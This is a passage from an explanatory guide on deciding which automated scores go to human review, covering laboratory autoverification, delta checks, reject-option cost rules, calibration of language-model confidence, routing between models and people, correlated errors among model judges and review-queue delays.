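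Some contradictions appear only when the software compares values with each other. Suppose two measurements normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9, and one is 1.5 SDs above its mean while the other is 1.5 SDs below. Neither crosses a two-SD limit, but the gap between them is 3 SDs. Such gaps have a standard deviation of only 0.45, so this one is 6.7 times that. The same calculation, extended to many features, can show how far a new input lies from the training data.

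A data-quality flag is evidence that the input is flawed, but the score may still be right, as when software reads a smudged form correctly. These flags also don't help when a scorer misjudges a clean input, as seems to have happened with the 1,400 essays in Massachusetts. They also miss blood taken from the wrong patient, because the sample is sound and the measurement accurate. *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors* puts the rate of such mix-ups at about one in 1,000 samples, which is probably an underestimate because many go unreported.

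### Block, review or annotate

A blocking flag stops anyone from releasing the score as it stands. In a system tested in 20 Chinese laboratories, staff cannot approve a report that breaks a rule of logic, such as the one about albumin (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination*). They have to find the fault and run the test again. A Barcelona hospital laboratory also blocks single results, printing the comment "Hemolyzed sample" in place of any result that burst red cells would distort (Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro, 2021, *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory*).

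A review flag leaves the decision to a person. When a result falls outside the usual limits or differs greatly from the patient's last one, Zhu and colleagues tell staff to check the medical history. Staff are to release the result if the history explains it and repeat the test if it doesn't.

An annotating flag adds a comment to the score when it is released. *Customized middleware experience in a tertiary care hospital hematology laboratory* reports that software added 6,263 comments about small red blood cells to blood counts in one year, listing likely causes such as iron deficiency. In 5,998 of those cases, nobody prepared a slide for manual review. These comments interpret the result, but software can attach a warning about a doubtful sample in the same way. Such a warning takes no reviewer's time, but it protects the patient only if the doctor reads it and knows what to do.

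Whether to block a result or send it for review depends on what a reviewer could do with it. If a blood sample has clotted, nobody can work out from the reading what a good sample would have shown, so blocking makes more sense than review. Essay-scoring programmes similarly replace the score of a blank or unreadable response with a condition code.

### Autoverification step by step

Clinical laboratories combine these flags in autoverification, in which software releases the results that pass its rules and holds the rest for staff. Gao, Zhao and colleagues built such a system at a Beijing hospital and describe it in *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing* (2024). HbA1c, the percentage of a patient's haemoglobin that has glucose attached, reflects blood sugar over the previous two to three months. Doctors use it to diagnose and monitor diabetes.

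Take an invented patient whose HbA1c is 7.1%, up from 6.4% four months earlier.

1. Control status: the software checks that the machine's latest control samples were within their limits. If they weren't, it releases nothing.
2. Instrument flags: the system uses 28 of the analyser's own warnings. In the data from which Gao and colleagues set their rules, 84% of warnings were for suspected haemoglobin variants, which can distort the measurement. This sample has none.
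3. Reporting limits: results between 4.5% and 7.5% pass, so 7.1% does.
4. Consistency: the software compares HbA1c with the patient's fasting glucose. For an HbA1c between 7% and 8%, glucose should lie between 4.2 and 12.6 mmol/L. This patient's is 8.0.
5. Delta check: a rise from 6.4% to 7.1% is a change of 10.9%, and the limit is 8.5%. The software holds the result.

A member of staff now has to decide whether the patient's diabetes has worsened or something has gone wrong with the sample.

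Some of these rules hold results that nobody suspects are wrong. The upper reporting limit of 7.5% was the 90th percentile of the hospital's earlier results, and most patients above it presumably had diabetes. Laboratories also hold critical values, which are results abnormal enough that the patient may be in danger, so that someone can phone the doctor.

In Gao and colleagues' test data, the consistency rule held 14.2% of all results for review, far more than the other rules combined. It had held about 4% in the data used to set the rule. Roughly 14.5% of the test results had no matching glucose measurement, which may explain the increase. If so, most results in the review queue were there because data was missing, not because measurements contradicted each other.

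Laboratories also combine the rules differently. Rimac and colleagues require a result to pass every rule. If a patient has an earlier result, the system used by Zhu and colleagues skips the reporting limits and applies the delta check, which compares the new result with the earlier one. This spares staff from rereading the same abnormal result every week for a patient with a chronic illness, but an error that affects both results equally will pass.

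### The delta check and the reference change value

A delta check compares a result with the same patient's previous one. Two results differ even if the patient's health has not changed, because measurements are imprecise and the body varies from day to day. The reference change value (RCV) is the largest difference that these two causes should normally produce:

RCV = √2 · z · √(CVa² + CVi²)

CVa, the analytical coefficient of variation, is the SD of repeated measurements of the same material, as a percentage of their mean. CVi is the corresponding figure for natural variation within one person. Combined, they give the variation of a single result, and the √2 accounts for variation in both the old and new results. The multiplier z determines how often two results from a patient in steady health will differ by more than the limit by chance. This happens in 5% of pairs of results when z is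 1.96 and 1% when z is 2.58.

For HbA1c, Gao and colleagues used a CVa of 2%, a CVi of 1.2% and a z of 2.58, which gives a limit of 1.414 × 2.58 × 2.33 = 8.5% of the earlier result. If a patient's earlier result was 6%, the next must differ by about 0.5 percentage points to trigger a review. If it was 10%, the difference must be 0.85 points.

Gao and colleagues compared this relative limit with a fixed limit of 0.5 points. The relative limit passed 98.8% of results and the fixed limit 95.4%. The fixed limit held results from 1,618 patients that the relative limit passed. Of these patients, 82% had diabetes or prediabetes, conditions in which HbA1c can swing widely. Gao and colleagues therefore preferred the relative limit, which is reasonable if the swings were real, but they did not count how many of these patients' held results were wrong.

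The formula assumes that a patient's health is steady, which is not true of many hospital patients. Hong, Cho and colleagues (2020), in *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks*, applied 99% limits to nearly 500,000 pairs of results from inpatients at a Korean hospital. About 1% of pairs should have exceeded the limits, but 35% of glucose pairs did, as did 8% of pairs for creatinine, a measure of kidney function. Yilmaz, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Moving percentage of failed delta checks*, found much the same at a Turkish hospital during a week when staff tested the analysers with control samples every two hours. Their creatinine limit of 19% should have flagged no more than 1% of sound results, but it flagged 17%.

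Hong and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the number of flags. Ignoring pairs in which both results were normal cut the flag rate for cholesterol from 13.2% to 2.3%, but the rate for glucose only from 35.3% to 34.9%. They counted flags rather than errors, so the reduction in workload may have meant catching fewer errors.

A failed delta check in one patient is weak evidence of a machine fault, but failures in many patients at once suggest one. Yilmaz and colleagues count rises and falls beyond the limit over the last 20 patients and raise an alarm if one direction clearly outweighs the other three times in a row. When they increased real results by 15%, the alarm came after a median of 34 patients. It also went off in eight of 55 batches with no added error.

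Delta checks can also detect swapped samples, and work best for tests where each person's level is stable but levels differ widely between people. Creatinine varies only about a quarter as much within a person as between people. For potassium the ratio is about three quarters, so another person's result could easily be mistaken for the patient's own. Rimac and colleagues recommend delta checks for frequently ordered tests with a low ratio, generally below 0.6.

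Even then, most alarms will be false. If one sample in 1,000 comes from the wrong patient, and a check catches 80% of those while holding 1% of the rest, only about 7% of the samples it holds will be true errors. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) describes machine-learning models for finding swapped samples. The estimated share of their alarms that were correct ranged from 1% to 75%, depending on the threshold.

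### How rules add up

The more tests a sample goes through, the more likely it is to be held, just as false alarms add up across control samples. *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2019) followed a system at a hospital in Shenyang that runs four clotting tests on each sample. In July 2017, the four tests passed 93.1%, 92.3%, 93.4% and 93.6% of the time. The software releases a sample only if it passes all four tests, and 77.9% of samples passed them all.

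If the failures had been independent, the share would have been

0.9306 × 0.9234 × 0.9344 × 0.9360 = 75.2%

The real figure is slightly higher because one clotted sample or one very ill patient can fail several tests at once. Had no sample ever failed two tests, 72.4% would have passed. Had the failures overlapped completely, 92.3% would have, so these flags were close to independent. (The software also applies logic rules to samples that pass all four tests, so the overlap was somewhat greater than the 77.9% implies.)

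Before the system went live, two reviewers checked its decisions for two months. In May they found five samples with tiny clots that the software would have released. Every value was within its limits, but the combination of slow clotting and low fibrinogen, a protein that clots use up, suggested clots. Wang and colleagues revised the rules to hold samples with that combination, and in June the reviewers found no misses. The software held 3,038 of 14,295 samples that month, and the reviewers judged 892 (29%) of the held samples to be problematic. These figures would not include errors that both the software and the reviewers missed.

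### Whether a higher pass rate shows a better rule

To reduce a heavy review load, Zhu and colleagues replaced the strict limits that experienced staff at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai had set by judgement. The new limits were percentiles of 113,956 past reports, and typically excluded the lowest and highest 2.5% of results. The team also added rules and changed the order of the rules. Across 20 laboratories and 2.2 million reports, pass rates rose by 19% to 51% relative to their earlier levels.

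An expert panel also judged a random sample of 20,996 reports by hand, and its judgments show what the laboratories gave up in return. The table counts a report as faulty if the panel would have held it.

| | Original system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 49.5% | 73.9% |
| Reports held for staff | 10,602 | 5,485 |
| Yield | 15% | 25% |
| Capture rate | 89% | 76% |
| Faulty reports released | 203 | 442 |

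The new system spared staff 5,117 reviews but released 239 more faulty reports, or one for every 21 reviews saved. Zhu and colleagues describe its effectiveness as comparable, partly because agreement with the panel rose from 56% to 78%. But that measure gives a false alarm the same weight as a missed fault, and most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. A laboratory should know about this trade-off but might still accept it, particularly if tired staff were already approving reports with little scrutiny.

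Pass rates also depend heavily on where a laboratory sets its limits. At the Turkish hospital, Ünlü Gül and colleagues raised the pass rate from 77% to 85% just by replacing the manufacturer's normal ranges with the 2nd and 98th percentiles of past results. The samples were the same, so the software was no better at telling good ones from bad. Gao and colleagues likewise chose the version of their HbA1c system with the highest pass rate, 83.7%, without counting the errors each version let through.

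*Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning* (Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol, 2026) reports that a machine-learning model caught more of the blood counts that needed review than a Thai hospital's rules did, while holding fewer of the others. The rules caught 89% of the counts that needed review and passed 46% of the rest, while the model caught 95% and passed 81%. The model's most influential inputs were the analyser's warnings about white blood cells, so much of the gain may come from weighing the warnings together instead of holding a count whenever any one appears. The training and test data came from the same hospital, so the model might do less well elsewhere.

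Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad recommend that studies of autoverification report wrongly released and wrongly held results separately. A pass rate alone combines the two, so it doesn't show how often either error occurs.

### Setting and retiring a flag

Before a flag takes effect, the laboratory can run it alongside ordinary human review. Rimac and colleagues recommend testing the software with invented results just below, at and just above every limit, then comparing its decisions on real results with those of staff. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* describes a laboratory that had widened its limits for electrolytes, such as sodium, by the error it considered tolerable. The software then approved some results that small disturbances in voltage or water quality had shifted slightly. Staff noticed the problem during the parallel manual review, and the laboratory returned to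 the narrower limits. Passed results also need occasional checks after launch. One thyroid-testing laboratory had staff reread one in 30 of them during its trial.

Once a flag is in use, a laboratory can calculate how often the reviews it triggers add something. *Improving laboratory criteria to reduce unnecessary peripheral blood smear reviews by pathologists* (Brown, Simonds and Mosse, 2026) reports this for the rules that send blood smears from a technologist to a pathologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The pathologist added nothing in 89% of 1,782 reviews. Three rules, for low platelets, high platelets and low white cell counts, had triggered 374 reviews, none of which led to a change, so the laboratory dropped them. Monthly reviews fell by 17%, and the share that added something rose from 7% to 16%.

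Dropping the three rules cannot account for all of that rise. Removing 17% of reviews, none of them useful, would raise a 7% yield only to about 8.4%, so chance or some other change must have contributed. A count of zero is also weaker evidence when there are few reviews. The rule for low white cell counts had triggered only 64 reviews, and even if nearly 5% of such reviews led to a change, 64 of them would produce none about one time in 20.

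Yield alone can mislead, because two flags may find the same errors. Gao and colleagues left out four of the analyser's 32 warnings because others already covered them. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro tested delta limits on 43 reports that staff already knew to be wrong, 31 because drip fluid had contaminated the sample and 12 because the sample was mislabelled. No single test caught more than two thirds of the errors, but five tests together caught all 43. Glucose found 21 of the contaminated samples but only three of the mislabelled ones, while creatinine found 10 of the mislabelled ones. A red cell count probably added little to haemoglobin, since each caught 17 contaminated and six mislabelled samples.

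Each of the five limits holds 10% of ordinary pairs for review, a rate the laboratory chose partly to suit the number of staff available. If the false alarms were independent, the five limits together would flag 41% of sound samples. Each flag is therefore best judged by how many errors it alone finds, compared with how many reviews it alone causes.

The harm of a miss can justify keeping a flag that seldom finds anything. *Identification of IV fluid contamination in complete blood counts* (Maucione, McLamb and colleagues, 2026) used machine learning to review a year of blood counts from two American medical centres. Of the inpatient counts the model could assess, it classed about 2% as contaminated, and the laboratories had reported all of these without a comment. Drip fluid dilutes the blood and makes a patient look anaemic. By the study's criteria, 6% to 9% of the transfusions it could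 assess were potentially unnecessary. The model relies on the patient's next blood count, so it could not have caught these results before they were reported.

The Vanderbilt laboratory also considered harm. It kept its rule for atypical lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, because a few of the changes made on review could have affected treatment, even though only 5% of those 332 reviews changed anything. Technologists could also still send a pathologist any smear that worried them. When they did so because they could not classify an abnormal cell, the pathologist changed or added to their reading 77% of the time, a higher rate than under any written rule.

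## Flagging cases by confidence and by the cost of error

The Vanderbilt laboratory used its own judgement to weigh possible harm to patients against pathologists' time. An organisation that can put figures on both, and knows how likely each automated score is to be right, can calculate which cases to review.

Let p be the chance that the automated score is right, C the cost of a wrong final score, c the cost of a review and h the reviewer's error rate. Releasing the score unchecked has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. A review costs c, plus an expected hC for the cases the reviewer gets wrong. Review is therefore cheaper when (1 − p)C is greater than c + hC. Dividing by C gives the rule:

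review when 1 − p > h + c/C

Suppose reviewers get 5% of cases wrong, a review costs 2 and an error costs 50. The right-hand side is 0.05 + 2/50 = 0.09, so every case with p below 0.91 goes to review. If p is 0.80, releasing the score costs 10 on average and reviewing it costs 4.50. If p is 0.95, releasing it costs 2.50 on average, which is less than the 4.50 for reviewing it.

Costlier errors justify reviewing more cases. If an error cost 5,000 instead of 50, the confidence threshold for review would rise from 0.91 to almost 0.95. It can't go above 0.95, because the reviewer is more likely than the machine to be wrong about cases beyond that point, and reviewing them would add errors even if it were free.

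Many decisions can go wrong in two ways, one worse than the other. Suppose a lender loses 200 by approving a bad loan and 20 by refusing a good one, and its reviewers misjudge 5% of good loans and 5% of bad ones. If a review still costs 2, the lender should review the machine's approvals when p is below 0.98, but its refusals only when p is below 0.59. Reviewing refusals is risky for the lender because a reviewer who overturns a correct refusal approves a bad loan. An applicant would probably consider a wrongful refusal the worse error.

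The consequences of an error also depend on what the score decides, so some triggers flag cases close to a pass mark. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) makes the more general point that a person may know something the machine doesn't, but consulting them is useful only if that knowledge would change the decision.

### Chow's reject option

The idea goes back to machines that read printed characters, which could reject a character too badly printed to read reliably instead of guessing. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, worked out which design minimises the expected cost, given a weight for the consequences of each decision, and which minimises the error rate for a given rejection rate.

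Engineers now call the solution to the first problem Chow's rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for two classes, in which an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c. The machine rejects a case when the probability that the case belongs to the first class lies between c and 1 − c. If c is 0.2, the machine classifies a case only when one class has a probability above 80%. This is the cost rule above with h set to zero, so rejection has the same cost whoever handles the rejected case.

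Chow later showed how errors fall as rejections rise. The slope of that trade-off equals the rejection threshold, as *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains, so the first rejections remove the most errors. With two classes, the least certain cases have almost a 50% chance of error, so rejecting 100 of them removes almost 50 errors. Once the threshold has fallen to a 9% chance of error, rejecting another 100 removes about nine.

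### When reviewers make the machine's mistakes

The cost rule requires the reviewer's error rate on the case in question, which may be far from their average. Some cases are hard for both people and AI. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the example of breast screening, where lesions that radiologists find difficult to diagnose are also difficult for AI.

Let a be the reviewer's error rate when the machine is wrong, and b their error rate when it is right. Review then pays when

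(1 − p)(1 − a) − pb > c/C

The first term is the chance that the reviewer corrects an error, and the second is the chance that they spoil a correct score. Suppose a reviewer misses 80% of the machine's errors but spoils only 1% of its correct scores. In a batch where the machine is right 95% of the time, this reviewer's overall error rate is 5%, as in the first example. But the threshold falls from 0.91 to 0.76 because each review is less likely to correct an error. The organisation should send this person fewer cases, and most of the machine's errors will remain however many it sends.

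Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, recruited 416 people online to answer 3,957 questions of the kind that arise in overseeing AI, such as whether a plan is unsafe or a statement deceptive. Three people answered each question without help, and the most common answer counted as the panel's. Their data imply that the panels were right on 36.7% of the questions that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong, and wrong on about 24% of those it got right. If those rates held at every level of confidence, replacing Sonnet's answer with the panel's would be worthwhile only when Sonnet had less than a 61% chance of being right, even if the panel were unpaid. Specialists might do much better.

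### Calibration

So far p has been the true chance that a score is right. In practice an organisation has only the machine's confidence score, which equals p only if the machine is well calibrated. For example, a well-calibrated machine is right in 80% of the cases where its confidence is 0.8.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is a common measure of the mismatch. Cases are grouped into bands by confidence, and each band has a gap between its average confidence and the share of its scores that are right. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each band, and it is zero when average confidence matches accuracy in every band.

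When the machine's confidence scores are too high, the cost rule releases cases it should send to review. Suppose the machine reports a confidence of 0.95 for each of 1,000 cases but is right on only 80% of them. The rule releases them all at an expected cost of 10,000, whereas reviewing them would have cost 4,500.

Gaps of this size occur in current models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90–100%, averaging about 98%, and was right about 82% of the time. Under the cost rule with a threshold of 0.91, nearly all of those answers would go unreviewed, although their error rate was twice the 9% above which the rule calls for review. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the clean version of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

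A more accurate scorer doesn't necessarily give more reliable confidence estimates. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, tested seven language models that judged whether students' science answers met a marking criterion. They compared three sources of confidence:

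- the model's own rating of its confidence from 1 to 10, which had an average ECE of 0.166;
- the share of five repeated runs that gave the same verdict, with an ECE of 0.229;
- the probability the model assigned to the word "yes" or "no" as it wrote its verdict, with an ECE of 0.235.

Asking the model how confident it was worked best and needed only one run instead of five. But 86% of the self-reported and word-probability scores were above 0.8, while the models were right roughly 70% to 78% of the time. Reviewing only the cases that scored below 0.5 would have sent almost nothing to review.

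The usual remedy is to recalibrate against cases with known answers. If scores with a stated confidence of 0.95 are right 80% of the time, the organisation reads 0.95 as 0.80. The correction has to be most accurate near the threshold. When the threshold is 0.91, a case is handled the same way whether its score's true chance of being right is 0.95 or 0.99.

Recalibration changes the confidence scores but usually leaves the cases in the same order, so it can't fix a machine whose confidence is as high when it is wrong as when it is right. A machine that is right 80% of the time and reports 0.80 for every case is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone choose which cases to review. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found no clear separation between models' confidence in their right and wrong answers. Shi and colleagues measured the probability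 that a right answer has a higher confidence score than a wrong one, which was 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Google's Gemini, where 0.5 is chance. Rescaling the scores improved their overall calibration without reliably identifying more of the errors.

When the probabilities are wrong, Chow's rule also no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each class. An essay scorer that is overconfident only about top marks could then have a stricter threshold for those marks.

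### Risk and coverage

A risk-coverage curve shows how useful a confidence score is without assuming that it is calibrated. To plot the curve, an evaluator sorts cases with known answers by the machine's confidence, from highest to lowest. Coverage is the share of cases the machine scores without review, or 100% minus the review rate. Risk is the error rate among those cases. If the confidence score is useful, risk falls as coverage shrinks.

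*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives the figures for a system that assigned 10,000 hospital stays to care pathways. The last column multiplies coverage by risk to show the error that would remain if reviewers made no mistakes.

| Confidence threshold | Coverage | Risk | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| 0.2 | 84% | 61.3% | 51% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 35.7% | 8.2% |
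| 0.6 | 8% | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 7.0% | 0.2% |

The confidence score sorts the cases well, since risk falls at every step, but the scorer itself is poor. People would have to decide 97% of the cases to get the error rate among the scorer's own decisions down to 7%, which would leave the scorer hardly worth using.

Setting aside more of the least confident cases doesn't always make the remaining scores more accurate. Doku proves that raising the confidence threshold never lowers accuracy if and only if no band of confidence is more accurate than all the cases above it. This condition failed in a test on film ratings, where the system learned from older ratings to predict later ones and based its confidence on how many ratings it had for the viewer and the film. Setting aside the least certain 10% of predictions reduced the typical error from 1.027 to 1.021 points, but setting aside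 25% raised it to 1.035. Even a large number of old ratings didn't show whether a viewer's taste had changed.

The curve should therefore come from recent cases. Disagreement among five versions of the film model, each trained from a different random start, was a better guide than the number of ratings. Setting aside the 25% of predictions with the most disagreement reduced the error from 1.024 to 1.001.

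Developers of short-answer graders often choose a threshold from such data. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) describes one system that uses answers with known marks to find a threshold that limits the machine's errors. Another uses the threshold that maximises Youden's index, which here is the capture rate minus the share of correct scores that go to review. The index doesn't account for the consequences of an error, so it would give the same threshold whether an error lost a pupil one mark in a practice quiz or a place at university.

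### Two thresholds

Many automated systems sort cases into two classes, such as fraudulent and legitimate payments, and report the probability that a case belongs to one of them. A probability near 0 or 1 means the decision is confident, and a probability near 0.5 means it is uncertain, so the organisation needs two thresholds. The system rejects cases below the lower threshold, accepts those above the upper one and sends the rest to a person.

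In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Goran Muric and Steven Minton simulated this policy on batches of 10,000 cases. In the main version, half the probabilities clustered near 0 and half near 1. They tried 30 values for each threshold and ran every combination 100 times, assuming the probabilities were calibrated and the reviewers made no mistakes.

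The main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted cases that deserved acceptance with the share of deserving cases that the system accepted. With 20% of cases reviewed, the best available F1 was about 0.93, and further review brought smaller and smaller gains.

The probabilities behind that result imply that the machine gets about 11.8% of cases wrong without review. Reviewing the most uncertain 20% of cases would catch about 40% of those errors and leave about 7% of all cases wrong. About three quarters of the reviewed cases would be false alarms. Most errors would get through even with accurate confidence scores and faultless reviewers, because many occur in cases with fairly high confidence scores. Among 1,000 cases scored at 90% confidence, about 100 would still be wrong.

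Reviewing the cases with scores closest to 0.5 maximises the number of correct decisions. To maximise F1, the review zone usually has to be lower, because the best single cut-off is half the highest F1 the machine can reach, and therefore never above 0.5.

Muric and Minton also applied the method to their company's software for matching records that refer to the same person or thing. They estimated an F1 above 0.985 with less than 3% of pairs sent to review. They didn't have the correct answers for these pairs, so they calculated F1 by assuming that the software's probabilities were calibrated. If those probabilities are inflated, so is the F1. The result shows that the calculation works on real scores, but not how many matches were wrong.

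### A fixed threshold or a quota

The cost rule sets a threshold without limiting the number of reviews. In the simulated batch, a threshold of 0.91 would send 57% of cases to review and capture about 81% of the errors. An organisation with enough reviewers for only 20% of cases can't follow the rule. Instead, it can set a quota and review the 20% of cases with the lowest confidence, which corresponds to the second of Chow's two goals.

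Measurement Incorporated, an American company that scores school tests, uses a scoring engine that gives each response a mark and a confidence value. People then score a quota from each batch, roughly the 10% with the lowest confidence. The company selects by batch because responses arrive over several weeks, and comparing each one with the whole population would delay the results. Texas also sends low-confidence essays to people.

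The company checked whether a quota within each batch flags the same responses as one threshold for the whole population. It compared the two methods on ten test items, each with about 71,000 to 74,000 responses. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.90 to 0.98, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the item with the least agreement, each method missed about 9% of the responses that the other flagged.

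The comparison supports using the quota as a practical substitute for the population threshold. It doesn't show that either method finds wrong scores, because nobody compared the flagged responses with expert judgements. The result also comes from batches that were evidently very similar.

A quota does worst when a whole batch is bad. If about 100 essays in a batch of 1,000 normally fall below the threshold set by the cost rule, a 10% quota covers them. But if a faulty scanner blurs a batch and 500 essays fall below the threshold, the quota still sends only 100 to review and releases the other 400. If the machine is right on three quarters of those, 100 wrong scores are released without review. A fixed threshold would send all 500 to reviewers, giving them five times their usual work. In an unusually clean batch, the quota makes reviewers spend time on essays that don't need review.

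If confidence scores rank cases correctly by their likelihood of error, a single threshold across all batches will catch at least as many errors as an equal quota for each batch, given the same total number of reviews. Some organisations adjust the threshold to the length of the queue. A simpler safeguard is to keep the quota and hold any batch in which far more cases than usual have low confidence. None of these methods helps if a fault doesn't lower the machine's confidence scores.

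### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold accounts only for the machine's reliability. But a review is worthwhile only if the reviewer is likely to do better than the machine, so some researchers train the routing rule on the reliability of both, an approach they call learning to defer.

The training data are cases with known answers and the decisions that the machine and the available experts made on them. In the two-stage version, developers first train the scorer, then leave it unchanged while they train a second program, the router. The router learns to predict a total penalty for each option on a new case, counting both the chance of an error and the fee for a consultation, and picks the option with the lowest penalty. In principle it could learn that people are better than the machine at judging irony but worse at checking arithmetic, and send them only the ironic essays.

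Collecting the training data is expensive because the standard method needs every expert's answer on every case. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues developed a method that consults at most one expert per case and focuses on cases where the candidate routers disagree (*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, 2025). It matched the standard method's accuracy with fewer than 40% of the consultations.

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) also lets the router choose what extra information to buy for the expert, such as more details of a suspicious transaction. An expert who is worse unaided can become the best choice if the information helps them enough to justify its price. On two datasets, one for fact-checking, the method had the lowest average loss at every price tested. In both of these frameworks an "expert" can be another model,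 so the results provide little evidence of how well a router can predict human reviewers.

Studies with real people have been less encouraging. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, used confidence to choose between the answers of GPT-5-mini and those of more than 420 people recruited online. On the test questions, the model alone was right 68.9% of the time and people 49.9%. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, but the study was far too small to distinguish this gain of 0.4 percentage points from chance. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. On questions about deception, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

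Routing had more room to improve accuracy in Shi and colleagues' study. Their human panels and Sonnet were about equally accurate, at 62.5% and 65.3%, and a perfect router would have reached 78.0%. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, calibration method and human-model pairing. Even with the best-performing routing rule in each, the average result was 0.3 points below using either the humans or the model alone, whichever was better overall. Routers trained on records of when people and a model had each been right gave inconsistent gains.

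These results came from online raters working on difficult questions, and a team of specialists reviewing a familiar kind of case may be easier to predict. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a router will find the cases where people do better just because such cases exist.

### Disagreement between scorers

An organisation that doesn't trust a scoring system's confidence estimates can score each case more than once and send those with differing scores to a human reviewer. The scores can come from two or more systems, or from repeated runs of one language model, whose answers vary because its output is partly random.

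Repeated runs are the easiest to arrange, but they often agree on a wrong answer. In tests by Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, graders gave the same verdict on all five runs 89.5% of the time, but about a quarter of the verdicts were wrong. Human reviewers who checked every split vote would see the other 10.5%. Even if all of those verdicts were wrong, the reviewers would catch only about two fifths of the errors.

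*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed batches of 50 runs on graduate-level science questions with four options. In 77% of the batches, OpenAI's 2025 model gpt-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Sending every batch below 80% agreement to human review would have caught only about 29% of the errors. For a smaller model from the same family, told to reason step by step, 28% of the high-agreement answers were wrong. An exploratory check of three newer Claude models found the same overconfidence in the most capable one.

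Using different models helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth with the formula

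effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 independent votes. However many similar judges an organisation added, the total would never exceed 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

The nine models were unanimous on 319 pairs and right on 90.9% of them. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right on 99.99%. Sending every other pair to people would capture about 90% of the panel's errors, but at a review rate of 68%, and the 29 unanimous errors would still go through. (The sample deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so an ordinary batch would need less review.)

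Other studies found similar overlap. When models failed a question in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a vote among 15 models was less accurate than the best single model. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed pupils' difficulties in mathematics tutoring sessions. They agreed with each other (kappa of 0.76 to 0.78) much more than with human experts (0.52 to 0.60). Better models may not fix this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more strongly correlated errors.

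A person is a more independent second scorer than another model. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the errors of Sonnet and Gemini correlated at 0.60, compared with 0.41 for the errors of people and a model. But having a person give every case a second score takes as much work as reviewing everything. If people see only the cases on which models disagree, they never see those on which the models agree on a wrong score, so they also need to review some cases on which the models agree.

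## Delay: how a review queue fills up

In the batch of 100,000 scores with errors of 1 SD, the two-SD rule flagged about 4,780 cases. At three minutes each, they take 239 hours to review, or a full day for 34 reviewers who each have seven productive hours. The three-SD rule flagged 311 cases, which take about 16 hours. Reviewers spend 45 minutes reading for each error they correct under the two-SD rule and 20 minutes under the three-SD rule, but the three-SD rule finds far fewer errors.

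The estimate depends heavily on the time per case. If each case takes five minutes, the two-SD queue needs 57 reviewers for the day. The number of flags can also misstate the workload. *QUEST* (2021), a paper on Facebook's review-queue simulator, notes that two users who report the same post at different times create two jobs. Facebook also has to divide reviewers' hours between enforcing its rules and labelling posts to train its software.

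### Why a nearly full queue is slow

Essays often arrive in one batch, but payments, blood samples and posts arrive all day. The wait then depends on λ, the number of flagged cases that arrive per hour, and μ, the number that reviewers can clear per hour. Dividing λ by μ gives the utilisation. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from a case's arrival to the end of its review is

mean time = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)

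The table applies the formula to a reviewer who can clear 10 cases an hour.

| Arrivals per hour | Utilisation | Mean time | Average number of cases in the system | Cases that take over four hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes | 1 | almost none |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | 4 | 0.03% |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour | 9 | 1.8% |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours | 19 | 13.5% |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 hours | 99 | 67% |

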